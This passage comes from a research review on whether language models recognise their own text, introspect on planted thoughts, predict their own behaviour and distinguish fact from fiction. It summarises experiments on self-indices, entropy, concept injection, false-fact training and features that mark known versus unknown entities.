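The ratio is small when the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version is far from both. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B it is 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version is about four times as far from the other two as they are from each other. Li and colleagues compute the same ratio for each role. They say a layer has a self-index if the assistant's ratio is the smallest in at least 80% of the test texts, and that a model has one if any layer beyond the first third of the network has one.

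Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. Li and colleagues also asked each model who wrote the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for messages in its own role and at most 7% for the others. Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven had a self-index. Another six had the index but did not recognise their messages, and twelve had neither. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance that all seven recognisers would fall among the 13 models with an index would be

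C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The standard for recognition was lenient: a model passed if it answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others. On one set of items, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 99% of its own messages, and LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B for only 24%. The standard for a self-index was stricter in one respect, since a network that kept all three roles equally far apart would fail it despite having all the information needed to answer the question. But none of the twelve models without an index used such information to answer, and letting them reason first did not help.

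Li and colleagues then altered the index. While the network read its own message, they replaced a small part of its state with the corresponding part from the user version. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less. The opposite edit made models claim the user's message as their own, although the size of this effect varied widely. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

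The edits also affected behaviour in a game that never mentions authorship. One message says that its writer has thought of a secret number, and the model must work out whether to guess the number or invite a guess. When gpt-oss-120b read its own announcement with the index removed, it switched to guessing in every game. Results from the other models were weaker, and two could not play well enough to take part. Even so, the effect suggests that some models use the index to decide what to do, as well as to answer questions about authorship.

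This bears on the philosophical claim that training on text does not necessarily teach a system to count itself as one source among others. Some models have evidently learned to do so, at least in the limited sense of treating one role as their own. Architecture alone does not explain which models learn this, since two earlier Qwen models with the same design as Qwen3.8-27B lack the index. The index also has no clear relation to the models' scores on graduate-level science questions. Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from training models to act as agents, but they did not test this.

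The ability can also depend on small details of formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When the researchers removed the block, the share of its own messages that the model claimed without reasoning fell from 79% to 10%. With reasoning, it still claimed 63%.

None of the 25 models had written the descriptions it read. A model that answered "you" correctly reported the role that the transcript assigned but was wrong about where the text came from. In an ordinary conversation, the assigned role matches the text's true source, so the role is usually what matters. The two differ when a developer prefills the assistant's message. A test of true authorship therefore has to vary who generated the text.

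### Entropy and the model's own writing

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did this by measuring how certain models were about what came next. If a model gives each possible next token v a probability p_v, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 2.3 when ten are. On its own chat answers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats. On ordinary web pages, its median entropy was 1.74 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

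Much of that gap could come from the difference between chat answers and web pages. For a fairer comparison, five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and lightning, and each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Because this was true for all five, one model writing unusually predictable prose cannot explain the result.

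The advantage for a model's own text grew with size, from roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depended on post-training. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy on all five sets of answers, but it had not written any of them. The answers labelled as its own came from the post-trained version.

A better comparison used OLMo-3 32B, whose developer published copies of the model from successive stages of training, so each copy could read its own text. The base model's entropy was essentially no lower on its own text than on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, entropy was lower on its own text when that text was in the assistant's message, but higher elsewhere. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the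 better of two answers, entropy was also lower on its own text in the user's message and on its own text with no role marker. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened the gap.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both worked here on text that the model had not just generated. The causal theory implied that a model would need to see the results of its own actions to learn to discount them, so it is surprising that recognition appeared so early. G. and Lindsey suggest a mechanism that could explain it. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. When they appended different tokens to the same text, the entropy of the next prediction changed by about

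ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

so a token that was more surprising than expected raised entropy, and an unsurprising one lowered it. The sensitivity a was similar in base and post-trained models. The constant β was near zero outside chat, but clearly negative at the start of an assistant's answer, which means that entropy fell there even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. Changing the network's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy. Post-training makes a model more confident about assistant text, which then contains fewer surprises, and this could lower entropy further without any separate sense of self.

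A fall in entropy also does not mean that the model discounts what it wrote. In the example of the research paper with an unknown author, a model that has guessed "Maxwell" should become more certain about its next words, because it is partway through a sentence about Maxwell, but not more certain that Maxwell wrote the paper. Entropy over tokens does not separate these two kinds of certainty. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that recognises its own text from one that mistakes its own guess for evidence, since both could show low entropy.

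### Asking a model whether it wrote something

A model may react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes mixed results from earlier experiments that asked models directly. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their outputs from other texts to some extent. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models chose the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it.

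*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a stronger ability in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model was shown one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. It assigned a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own summaries, and a probability near zero to having written those by people. It also classified famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though it had memorised them and its entropy on them was very low. It therefore cannot have relied on low entropy alone.

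The model's answers also did not match authorship exactly. It claimed to have written summaries that came from its base version, and it gave only a 5% probability that it had written summaries it produced while playing a pirate. It seems to have judged whether a text sounded like its usual assistant character. This is a useful clue to authorship when other authors write differently, but a poor one when a user pastes in a paragraph in the same style.

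In a conversation, a model may also be able to use what it was about to write as a clue. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open requests such as "Think of a food" and found that it usually settled on one topic before producing its first token. They sometimes prefilled the answer with a different topic. The model then answered and judged whether someone had prefilled the beginning. In the five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

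To find what the verdict was based on, the researchers replaced what the network had stored while reading the user's request, after the answer was complete. If the model had freely chosen a food, they substituted the stored state from a request to describe haggis. The model then reported a prefill that had never happened. When they made the opposite substitution, it classified real prefills as its own text. The verdict must therefore have come from comparing the finished answer with the stored plan when the model was asked. Changing only the parts of the state that represented entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, so the explicit report did not use the signal behind the fall in entropy.

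Jack Lindsey's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* had reported something similar in Claude models. The model was given a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then used concept injection. He recorded the network's activity just before it answered a question about bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the network's state in a different conversation. When he added this "bread" pattern before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it, a confabulation in almost the clinical sense. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The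 model's answer therefore depended on its earlier state, and altering that state could make the answer wrong.

### Planted thoughts in text and pictures

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a thought, and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best at this, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These were not lucky guesses, because the ordinary Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The models detected the concept before writing anything about it, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* stresses that the models usually failed, and that the details they added about their supposed experience may have been embellishment.

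Post-training seems to matter here too. None of the base models Lindsey tested had a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a post-trained assistant.

Detecting an injected thought is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that they could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. The models had some information that something was unusual, but they tended to make up the content, naming a common, concrete word that the researchers had not injected.

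Researchers can test the distinction between seeing and imagining more directly with images. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to six models that accept images. On some trials they also injected the concept of an object into the model. They asked the model what it saw, whether they had injected a thought, and what that thought was.

Only Gemma-3-27B named injected concepts reliably. When shown a blank grey image, it named the concept as a thought rather than something it saw in 35% of trials. When a prompt asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same injection produced the concept in 3% of trials, so asking about thoughts made a difference. The model falsely reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one.

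This ability was fragile. When the picture showed an unrelated object, the model's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. When the researchers doubled the strength of the injection, the model reported the injected object as visible in 51% of trials. Asking about the thought before asking about the picture reduced its success rate to zero. With another wording, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures when nothing had been injected. For example, it reported the thought "temptation" when shown an apple.

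The researchers also asked for ordinary captions of 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts. When they injected the representation of an absent object into the part of the network that processes the image, 87% of the captions mentioned the object, compared with none without the injection. But when they asked whether the object was in the picture, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated object had a similar effect. A model can therefore mention an object in a caption even if it would answer "no" when asked whether the object is in the picture.

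These captions come closer to factual hallucination than anything in the text experiments, because they contain false statements about the world that came from inside the network. The experiment shows one way hallucination could arise, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens when nobody plants a concept.

### Self-descriptions

A model that could recognise each of its sentences might still know little about its habits as a writer. If it did know them, users could ask it how often it invents things. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge with nine behavioural evaluations, such as whether a model misuses a tool or lies under pressure. The 12 model entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would show a behaviour under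 different conditions, and the researchers correlated these predictions with its measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

The average correlation was 0.04 for predictions made from only a description of the situation. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject, but it did.

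When the models could see the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the models' own behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour better still, at 0.35. The self-descriptions seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants rather than knowledge specific to each model.

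Putting "you" in the question did lower the rates of harmful behaviour that models predicted, by about 15 percentage points compared with questions about AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

The evaluation closest to a test of factual knowledge measured how well models did in different academic subjects. When a model was shown the questions, its predictions about itself had a correlation of 0.43 with its results, and its predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.40. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because largely the same subjects were hard for all the models, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added little to a general prediction. But self-descriptions were also poor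 on the evaluations where models differed most, where there was much more to know about each model.

### From authorship to factual error

G. and Lindsey found that a model's reports of authorship and changes in its entropy depend on different signals, whereas Li and colleagues found that similar edits to the self-index change both a model's answer about who wrote a message and its next-token predictions. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Li and colleagues changed the role while keeping the words fixed, and information about the role could affect both the model's answer and its predictions. G. and Lindsey kept the role fixed and changed whether the text matched the model's plan. A mismatch raised entropy, but the model's answer about authorship depended on a separate comparison that it made only when asked.

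The difference between reacting and reporting also limits what we can infer from a model's answers. Six of Li and colleagues' models represented their own role internally but did not use this to recognise their messages, so a wrong answer to "who wrote this?" is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. A right answer is equally weak evidence that it uses the information while writing, because Llama checked its plan only when it had to give a verdict.

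Most of these results come from open models that are smaller or older than the leading commercial ones. Ranjan and colleagues' models did poorly on a task that a larger or newer model might find easy. The entropy effect grew with model size, but Li and colleagues found only a modest relation between total size and recognition, so we can't assume that the best current models have solved the problem. Blandfort and Pawar did test frontier models and found no detectable improvement in model-specific knowledge. The conversations were also short and simple. G. and Lindsey point out that an agent's transcript mixes its own text with large amounts of material from files and tools, and they do not know how well recognition works in that setting.

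No experiment on text measured whether a model that recognises its own words makes fewer false statements. A made-up partner for the word "apple" is neither true nor false, and Li and colleagues' messages were neutral descriptions whose truth did not matter to the experiment. G. and Lindsey did not compare the entropy of a model's correct answers with that of its incorrect ones. Even perfect recognition would not solve the birthday problem, because knowing where a claim came from does not establish whether it is true.

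Recognition could still affect how much a model relies on what it has already written after its first error. Researchers could test this with Li and colleagues' edits. They could take a conversation in which the model has stated a false birthday, change only the internal mark of who said it, and measure how often the model repeats or withdraws the date. If the mark made no difference, teaching models to track authorship would probably do little to stop an invented fact from spreading through a conversation.

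## Experiments on whether models can tell fact from fiction

Language models learn from a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that novels and stories made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. Much of this fiction is easy to identify because other texts describe it as fiction. Reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites, for example, describe Hogwarts as a school in a series of novels. But no review or encyclopedia covers a bookstore or a birthday that the model has just made up. To avoid stating its own inventions as facts, a model would have to identify them as invented without such descriptions.

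### Questions about things that do not exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested language models on exam questions about imaginary things, a task they called imaginary question answering. One model invented a concept in a subject such as physics or religion and wrote a multiple-choice question that treated it as real, marking one of four options as correct. A second model then answered the question in a new session, with the options shuffled. GPT-4o, for example, wrote a question about which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith. The options included an eclipse of twin moons and the rising of a blue comet.

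Since there is no Zorban faith, a model can only guess and should pick the marked option 25% of the time. Across 13 models and 17 subjects, models picked the marked option on an average of 54% of the questions they answered. In another version, the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept before writing the question. The answering model never saw the paragraph, but its agreement with the first model rose to 86%.

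The questions do contain clues. When a question came from a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest of the four, though always choosing the longest would not have produced 86%. Choosing the option with the most predictable wording, as measured by a model, worked only about as well as human guessing. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that predates ChatGPT, scored close to chance, while the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well as their post-trained versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the models learned to imagine alike from their pretraining data.

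If so, agreement between models is weak evidence that a claim is true. Shanahan and colleagues' test for made-up answers is also limited, because it relies on those answers varying when the question is repeated. The test works for birthdays because no date is more fitting than another. A question about an invented concept, though, may contain enough hints for several models to fill in the same details.

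The agreement does not show that the models believed the concepts were real. They answered partly because the prompt told them to give a letter and nothing else. Some still refused, and Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph, compared with 87% of those written from one. Zhou and colleagues then added a fifth option stating that the concept did not exist, and separately asked the models whether each invented paragraph described a real concept. The models identified paragraphs as fictional much more often than they chose the fifth option on the matching questions.

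This is the more troubling result because the models could recognise some inventions when asked directly, yet often answered as though the same inventions were real. Every question had a false premise, and the fifth option gave the models an explicit way to reject it. However, all 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages come from systems that developers have since replaced several times.

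### Real or fictional?

A simpler test uses single names. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, gave models text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. For an entity e, the model's estimate that it is real is

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

averaged over several wordings. The average of p(e) for real things minus its average for fictional things gives the model's separation of the two. A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the model does not distinguish them at all.

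In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They matched each fictional name with a real one of the same type. One set used famous fictions, such as Hogwarts (paired with Eton College) and the Tyrell Corporation (paired with Toyota). The other used names invented for the experiment, such as the mineral orrenite (paired with olivine) and the Ondari River (paired with the Irrawaddy). Each set had 24 pairs, and the separation was 0.992 for famous fiction and 0.938 for invented names.

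The score was lower mainly because the real things in that set, such as the spice asafoetida and the town of Ravenglass, were more obscure, and the model gave them a slightly lower probability of being real. It still gave the invented names, such as orrenite, an average probability of only 0.8%.

Training models on documents written as though one false fact were true made them much more likely to treat invented names as real. Averaged over 25 models, each trained on a different false fact, the separation for invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620. The average probability the models gave to an invented name being real rose to 34%, although they had never seen these names. The separation for famous fiction stayed high, at 0.925, and the models remained as confident as before about real things.

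Famous fiction does not always hold up so well. Nutter and colleagues tested two larger models before and after training on fabricated documents, and both lost much of their separation for famous fiction too:

| Model | Famous fiction, before | Famous fiction, after | Invented names, before | Invented names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.386 | 0.874 | 0.314 |
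| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.865 | 0.503 | 0.780 | 0.226 |

The 8-billion-parameter model was tested with different names and documents, so little can be learned about the effect of size from its row. Within each row, the separation fell further for invented names than for famous fiction, but the difference was modest for Qwen3-14B. That model's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. A model's ability to recognize fiction seems to weaken somewhat less when the fiction is famous, but even its knowledge that Harry Potter is a character can evidently change.

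The models' initial scepticism about invented names also depended on the names. Before training on documents that mentioned the invented things, Qwen3-14B gave them an average probability of 25% of being real, and Llama-3.3-70B gave 39%, which are high figures for things that do not exist. The test also forces a choice between "real" and "fictional". Somebody who had never heard of either Ravenglass or the Ondari River ought to answer "I don't know", but the test doesn't allow that answer.

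### When fiction changes answers about the world

Fiction might affect which claims about the real world a model accepts, even if the model classifies the fiction correctly. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this on 21 open models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They asked each model whether a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. Then they asked again with 100 other statements before the question. In some runs, these statements came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is in the Pacific Ocean. In other runs, the statements used invented names, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

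Dies and colleagues count a belief retraction when a model accepts a true statement at first but no longer accepts it after reading the other statements:

retraction rate = (true statements accepted at first but not afterwards) / (true statements accepted at first)

A model that accepted 300 true statements and then stopped accepting 150 of them would have a rate of 0.5.

With invented names, the median model retracted just over half of its correct answers about cities. With statements from fiction it retracted 27%, and only 17% when those statements were all correct within their stories. The pattern was similar for the meanings of words, where the median rates were 49% and 67% for two kinds of invented word, 34% for fiction in general, and 29% for statements correct within their stories.

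Dies and colleagues link the difference to familiarity. They generated the invented names so that pairs of letters occurred about as often as in real or fictional names, which makes odd spelling an unlikely explanation. The invented statements were also less predictable to the models than the fictional ones, as expected if the training data contained nothing similar.

Unfamiliar inventions do more damage, plausibly because a model has less reason to treat them differently from facts. It can recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon, and a claim about a cartoon has no bearing on where Surat is. But Norminsk belongs to no story the model knows, and a claim about it has the same form as a true claim about a real city, so whatever the model concludes about one may spread to the other.

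But the experiment does not show that the models stopped believing that Surat is in India. Dies and colleagues count the answer "neither true nor false" as a retraction, but after 100 lines about nonexistent places, a model could give that answer because it reasonably guesses that the questions concern made-up geography. The retractions also clustered around statements that were already debatable, such as that Lima is in the United States (there is a Lima in Ohio) or that a violin is a string. When the researchers applied the same relabelling to probes instead of prompts, the median rates stayed below 8%. So "retraction" may be too strong a word for a change of answer, though a user who pastes in several pages of invented material would still have reason to worry about the replies.

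Models can also bring real-world facts into fiction. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked four models for 500-word stories in which a given statement was true. Every story about a fictional statement followed the same plot. Unicorns, for instance, were thought not to exist until somebody went deep into the jungle and found one. None of the models wrote about a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

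Khatun and Brown conclude that the models have no stable picture of the world that they could alter for a story. The stories are weak evidence for this because they fit just as well with the models having a picture of the real world so stable that they kept returning to it. Discovering a unicorn is also a popular plot.

Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. They asked nine models about 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracy theories and fiction, and worded the question about each statement in several ways. One statement was that computer companies deliberately release programs with errors to sell upgrades. When the user claimed to believe this, Mistral-7B replied that it was not true. When the user claimed to believe it was false, the model agreed, but then described the practice as common in the software industry. Only two models, Zephyr 7B and GPT-4 Turbo,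 were fairly consistent.

These models date from 2023 or earlier, and some of their contradictions came from sycophancy. GPT-3, for example, tended to agree with the user whichever side the user took. A test that mentions the user's opinion therefore measures both how the model judges the statement and how it responds to someone else's opinion of it.

### What a person believes and what is true

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions built from true and false statements. Its 13 tasks separate judging whether a statement is true from judging whether the speaker or a third person believes it. Some involve a chain such as "James knows that Mary knows". In the most revealing task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

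GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% of the time when it was false. The final version of the study covered 24 models and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models.

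The same newer models did well on two related tasks. They judged both true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. They can evidently represent a person who believes something false, but they have trouble when that person is the user.

The models corrected the user's mistake instead of answering the question. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School calls this a premature fact check. He says a system should first register what the speaker believes and then, if appropriate, verify it. When a model tells users they do not hold a belief they have just stated, its answer contradicts the conversation, even if the belief is false. This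 is a failure of faithfulness rather than factuality. In a small way, the model also replaces the user's view with its own.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested whether models fail because they lack an ability. They gave the same task to ten open models and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false claims.

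Nguyen and Salim also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. In about 43% of a sample, the reasoning consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, the models answered correctly 25% of the time when they reasoned this way and 76% of the time when they didn't. To test whether the checking caused the errors, the researchers told the models either to fact-check or not to. Telling them not to raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four expressions of belief, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

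Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the model answers whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. The effect of a single instruction supports their explanation, since an instruction can hardly give a model an ability it lacks. Even with the instruction, models failed to acknowledge about one false belief in five. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, and each of their tests lasted only one turn.

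Some of the errors are also understandable. People who have just stated a belief seldom need to be told that they hold it, so a model may reasonably interpret the question as being about whether the belief is true. In ordinary English, a person can remember that something happened only if it did, so "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false. The meaning of "remember" can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was almost as large with "I am certain", which does not imply that the claim is true.

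Short stories offer a way to test this without involving the user. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gave open Qwen2.5 models stories in which a character is wrong about an object's colour, then asked for the believed colour, the real colour, or just the colour. When asked just for the colour, the models gave the real one by default. This is sensible, and most of them were base models, which had learned to do it from predicting text alone. But the "real" colour is also fictional, so a model can distinguish a character's mistake from the facts of the story without distinguishing the story from the real world.

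### Recognising invention without a label

These experiments may mean that models know which famous works are fiction but have no general way to recognize when something is invented. The comparison between Bikini Bottom and Norminsk supports this interpretation, as does the sharper fall in separation for invented names after training on a false fact. The imaginary exam questions are also consistent with it, since the models had never read that the Zorban faith was fictional.

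The strongest evidence against this reading is the performance of Qwen3-8B before the extra training. Nobody had told it that orrenite was fictional, yet it gave almost no credence to orrenite or the other invented names. It might have done this by calling anything unfamiliar fictional, a crude rule that works perfectly when every unfamiliar name on a test is invented. The rule would fail on real things that the model had barely encountered, but Sutradhar and Roger's real examples may not reveal this failure because they are well documented, though obscure to most people.

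A better rule would account for how likely the model would be to have heard of the thing if it existed. Anyone who knows some geography can reject the "Zathrian Ocean", one of the invented names in the test, because there are few oceans and all of them are famous. The invented painter "Colette Aubrimon" is harder to reject, because thousands of real painters are almost unknown. A model that used this rule should be confident that the ocean is invented and unsure about the painter. Average scores over all the names cannot show whether any model uses it.

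It is also possible that models check a claim mainly for conflict with what they already know, and seldom for evidence that supports it. This would explain why they so readily answered questions about imaginary concepts and corrected users' false beliefs in KaBLE without being asked. A common misconception conflicts with a great deal of training text, while the Zorban faith and a wrong birthday for Adam Kalai conflict with nothing. But the explanation is incomplete, because a model may describe Galileo's influence on Aristotle even though that conflicts with dates it can give correctly.

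The result with the fifth option suggests that part of the problem is that models don't always use their ability to tell fact from fiction. They could often label a paragraph as fictional but then failed to act on this when answering. ChatGPT showed a similar gap in the snowballing experiment, where it gave false justifications but could reject most of them. If this is the main problem, getting models to check their claims as they write could prevent many hallucinations. A model that has no general way to tell when it is making something up would gain little from checking and would need an outside source.

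An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by mixing newly invented names with real names that are just as rare in the training data, matched for type and spelling. The models would need to be allowed to say that they don't know. If they gave more credence to the rare real names than to the invented ones, the claim that they lack a general test would be wrong. The researchers could then ask the same models ordinary questions about each name, without suggesting that any might be fictional. If a model identified the invented names in the first part but described them as real in the second, it would be failing to use its ability to tell them apart when answering ordinary questions.

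The other half of the interpretation, that models reliably identify famous fiction as fiction, could also be wrong. It would be wrong if training on fabricated documents reduced the separation for famous fiction as much as for invented names. Qwen3-14B came fairly close to this, losing 0.46 of its separation for famous fiction and 0.56 for invented names.

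## Evidence from inside the network about what a model knows

The tests with invented paragraphs and false justifications suggested that a model may have information that distinguishes what it knows from what it invents, but not use it. Follow-up questions cannot determine whether this is true, because a new question may start a new computation instead of revealing what the network represented the first time. Researchers have therefore trained models to predict whether they will answer correctly, and have read and altered the network's internal states while it answers.

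### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, a model answered a question, then read the question again with its own answer and judged whether the answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". When the prompt included examples of such judgments, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge, perhaps because the mistakes were more obvious.

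The researchers then trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before seeing any answer. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then added an extra output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the share of right answers. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions, where chance would give 0.5. Without further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on programming problems and 0.61 on supplying the last word of a passage. The predicted probabilities were often badly calibrated on these new tasks.

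P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed above the question.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on its own questions and 41% on model A's. P(IK) therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the difference averaged only about six percentage points. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar found that newer models' descriptions of themselves mostly reflected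 general knowledge about AI assistants.

Training for P(IK) changed the whole network, so the result shows that a model can learn to report what it knows, but not that a model without this training uses that information when it answers a question.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Evidence that models do consult something of this kind comes from work on features. Researchers treat a network's state at each layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to some property of the text, such as being about basketball. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each state *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

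x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, each a is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. For any one piece of text, most strengths are zero. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of one direction to its state while it runs, changing x to x + αd, and observe how the output changes. The concept injection that Lindsey used to plant thoughts in Claude is a form of steering.

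*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that distinguish things a model knows about from things it doesn't. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown names, across all four subjects. For example, the film title *12 Angry Men* activated the known-name feature, and the made-up *20 Angry Men* activated the unknown-name feature.

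The researchers then steered the post-trained version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer nearly every time. The same steering made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the network's weights, the model declined much less often than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

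These effects came partly from a change in how the network retrieves facts. In Gemma, the early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. In later layers, components called attention heads retrieve facts, such as a player's birthplace, from that token. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

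The steering added a direction about twice as large as the state. A change that large could disrupt a network whatever its direction, so Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten randomly chosen features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without a chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked it which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declined by default. The unfamiliar name activated further features that strengthened this default.

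Michael Jordan's name instead activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features and allowed the model to write "basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

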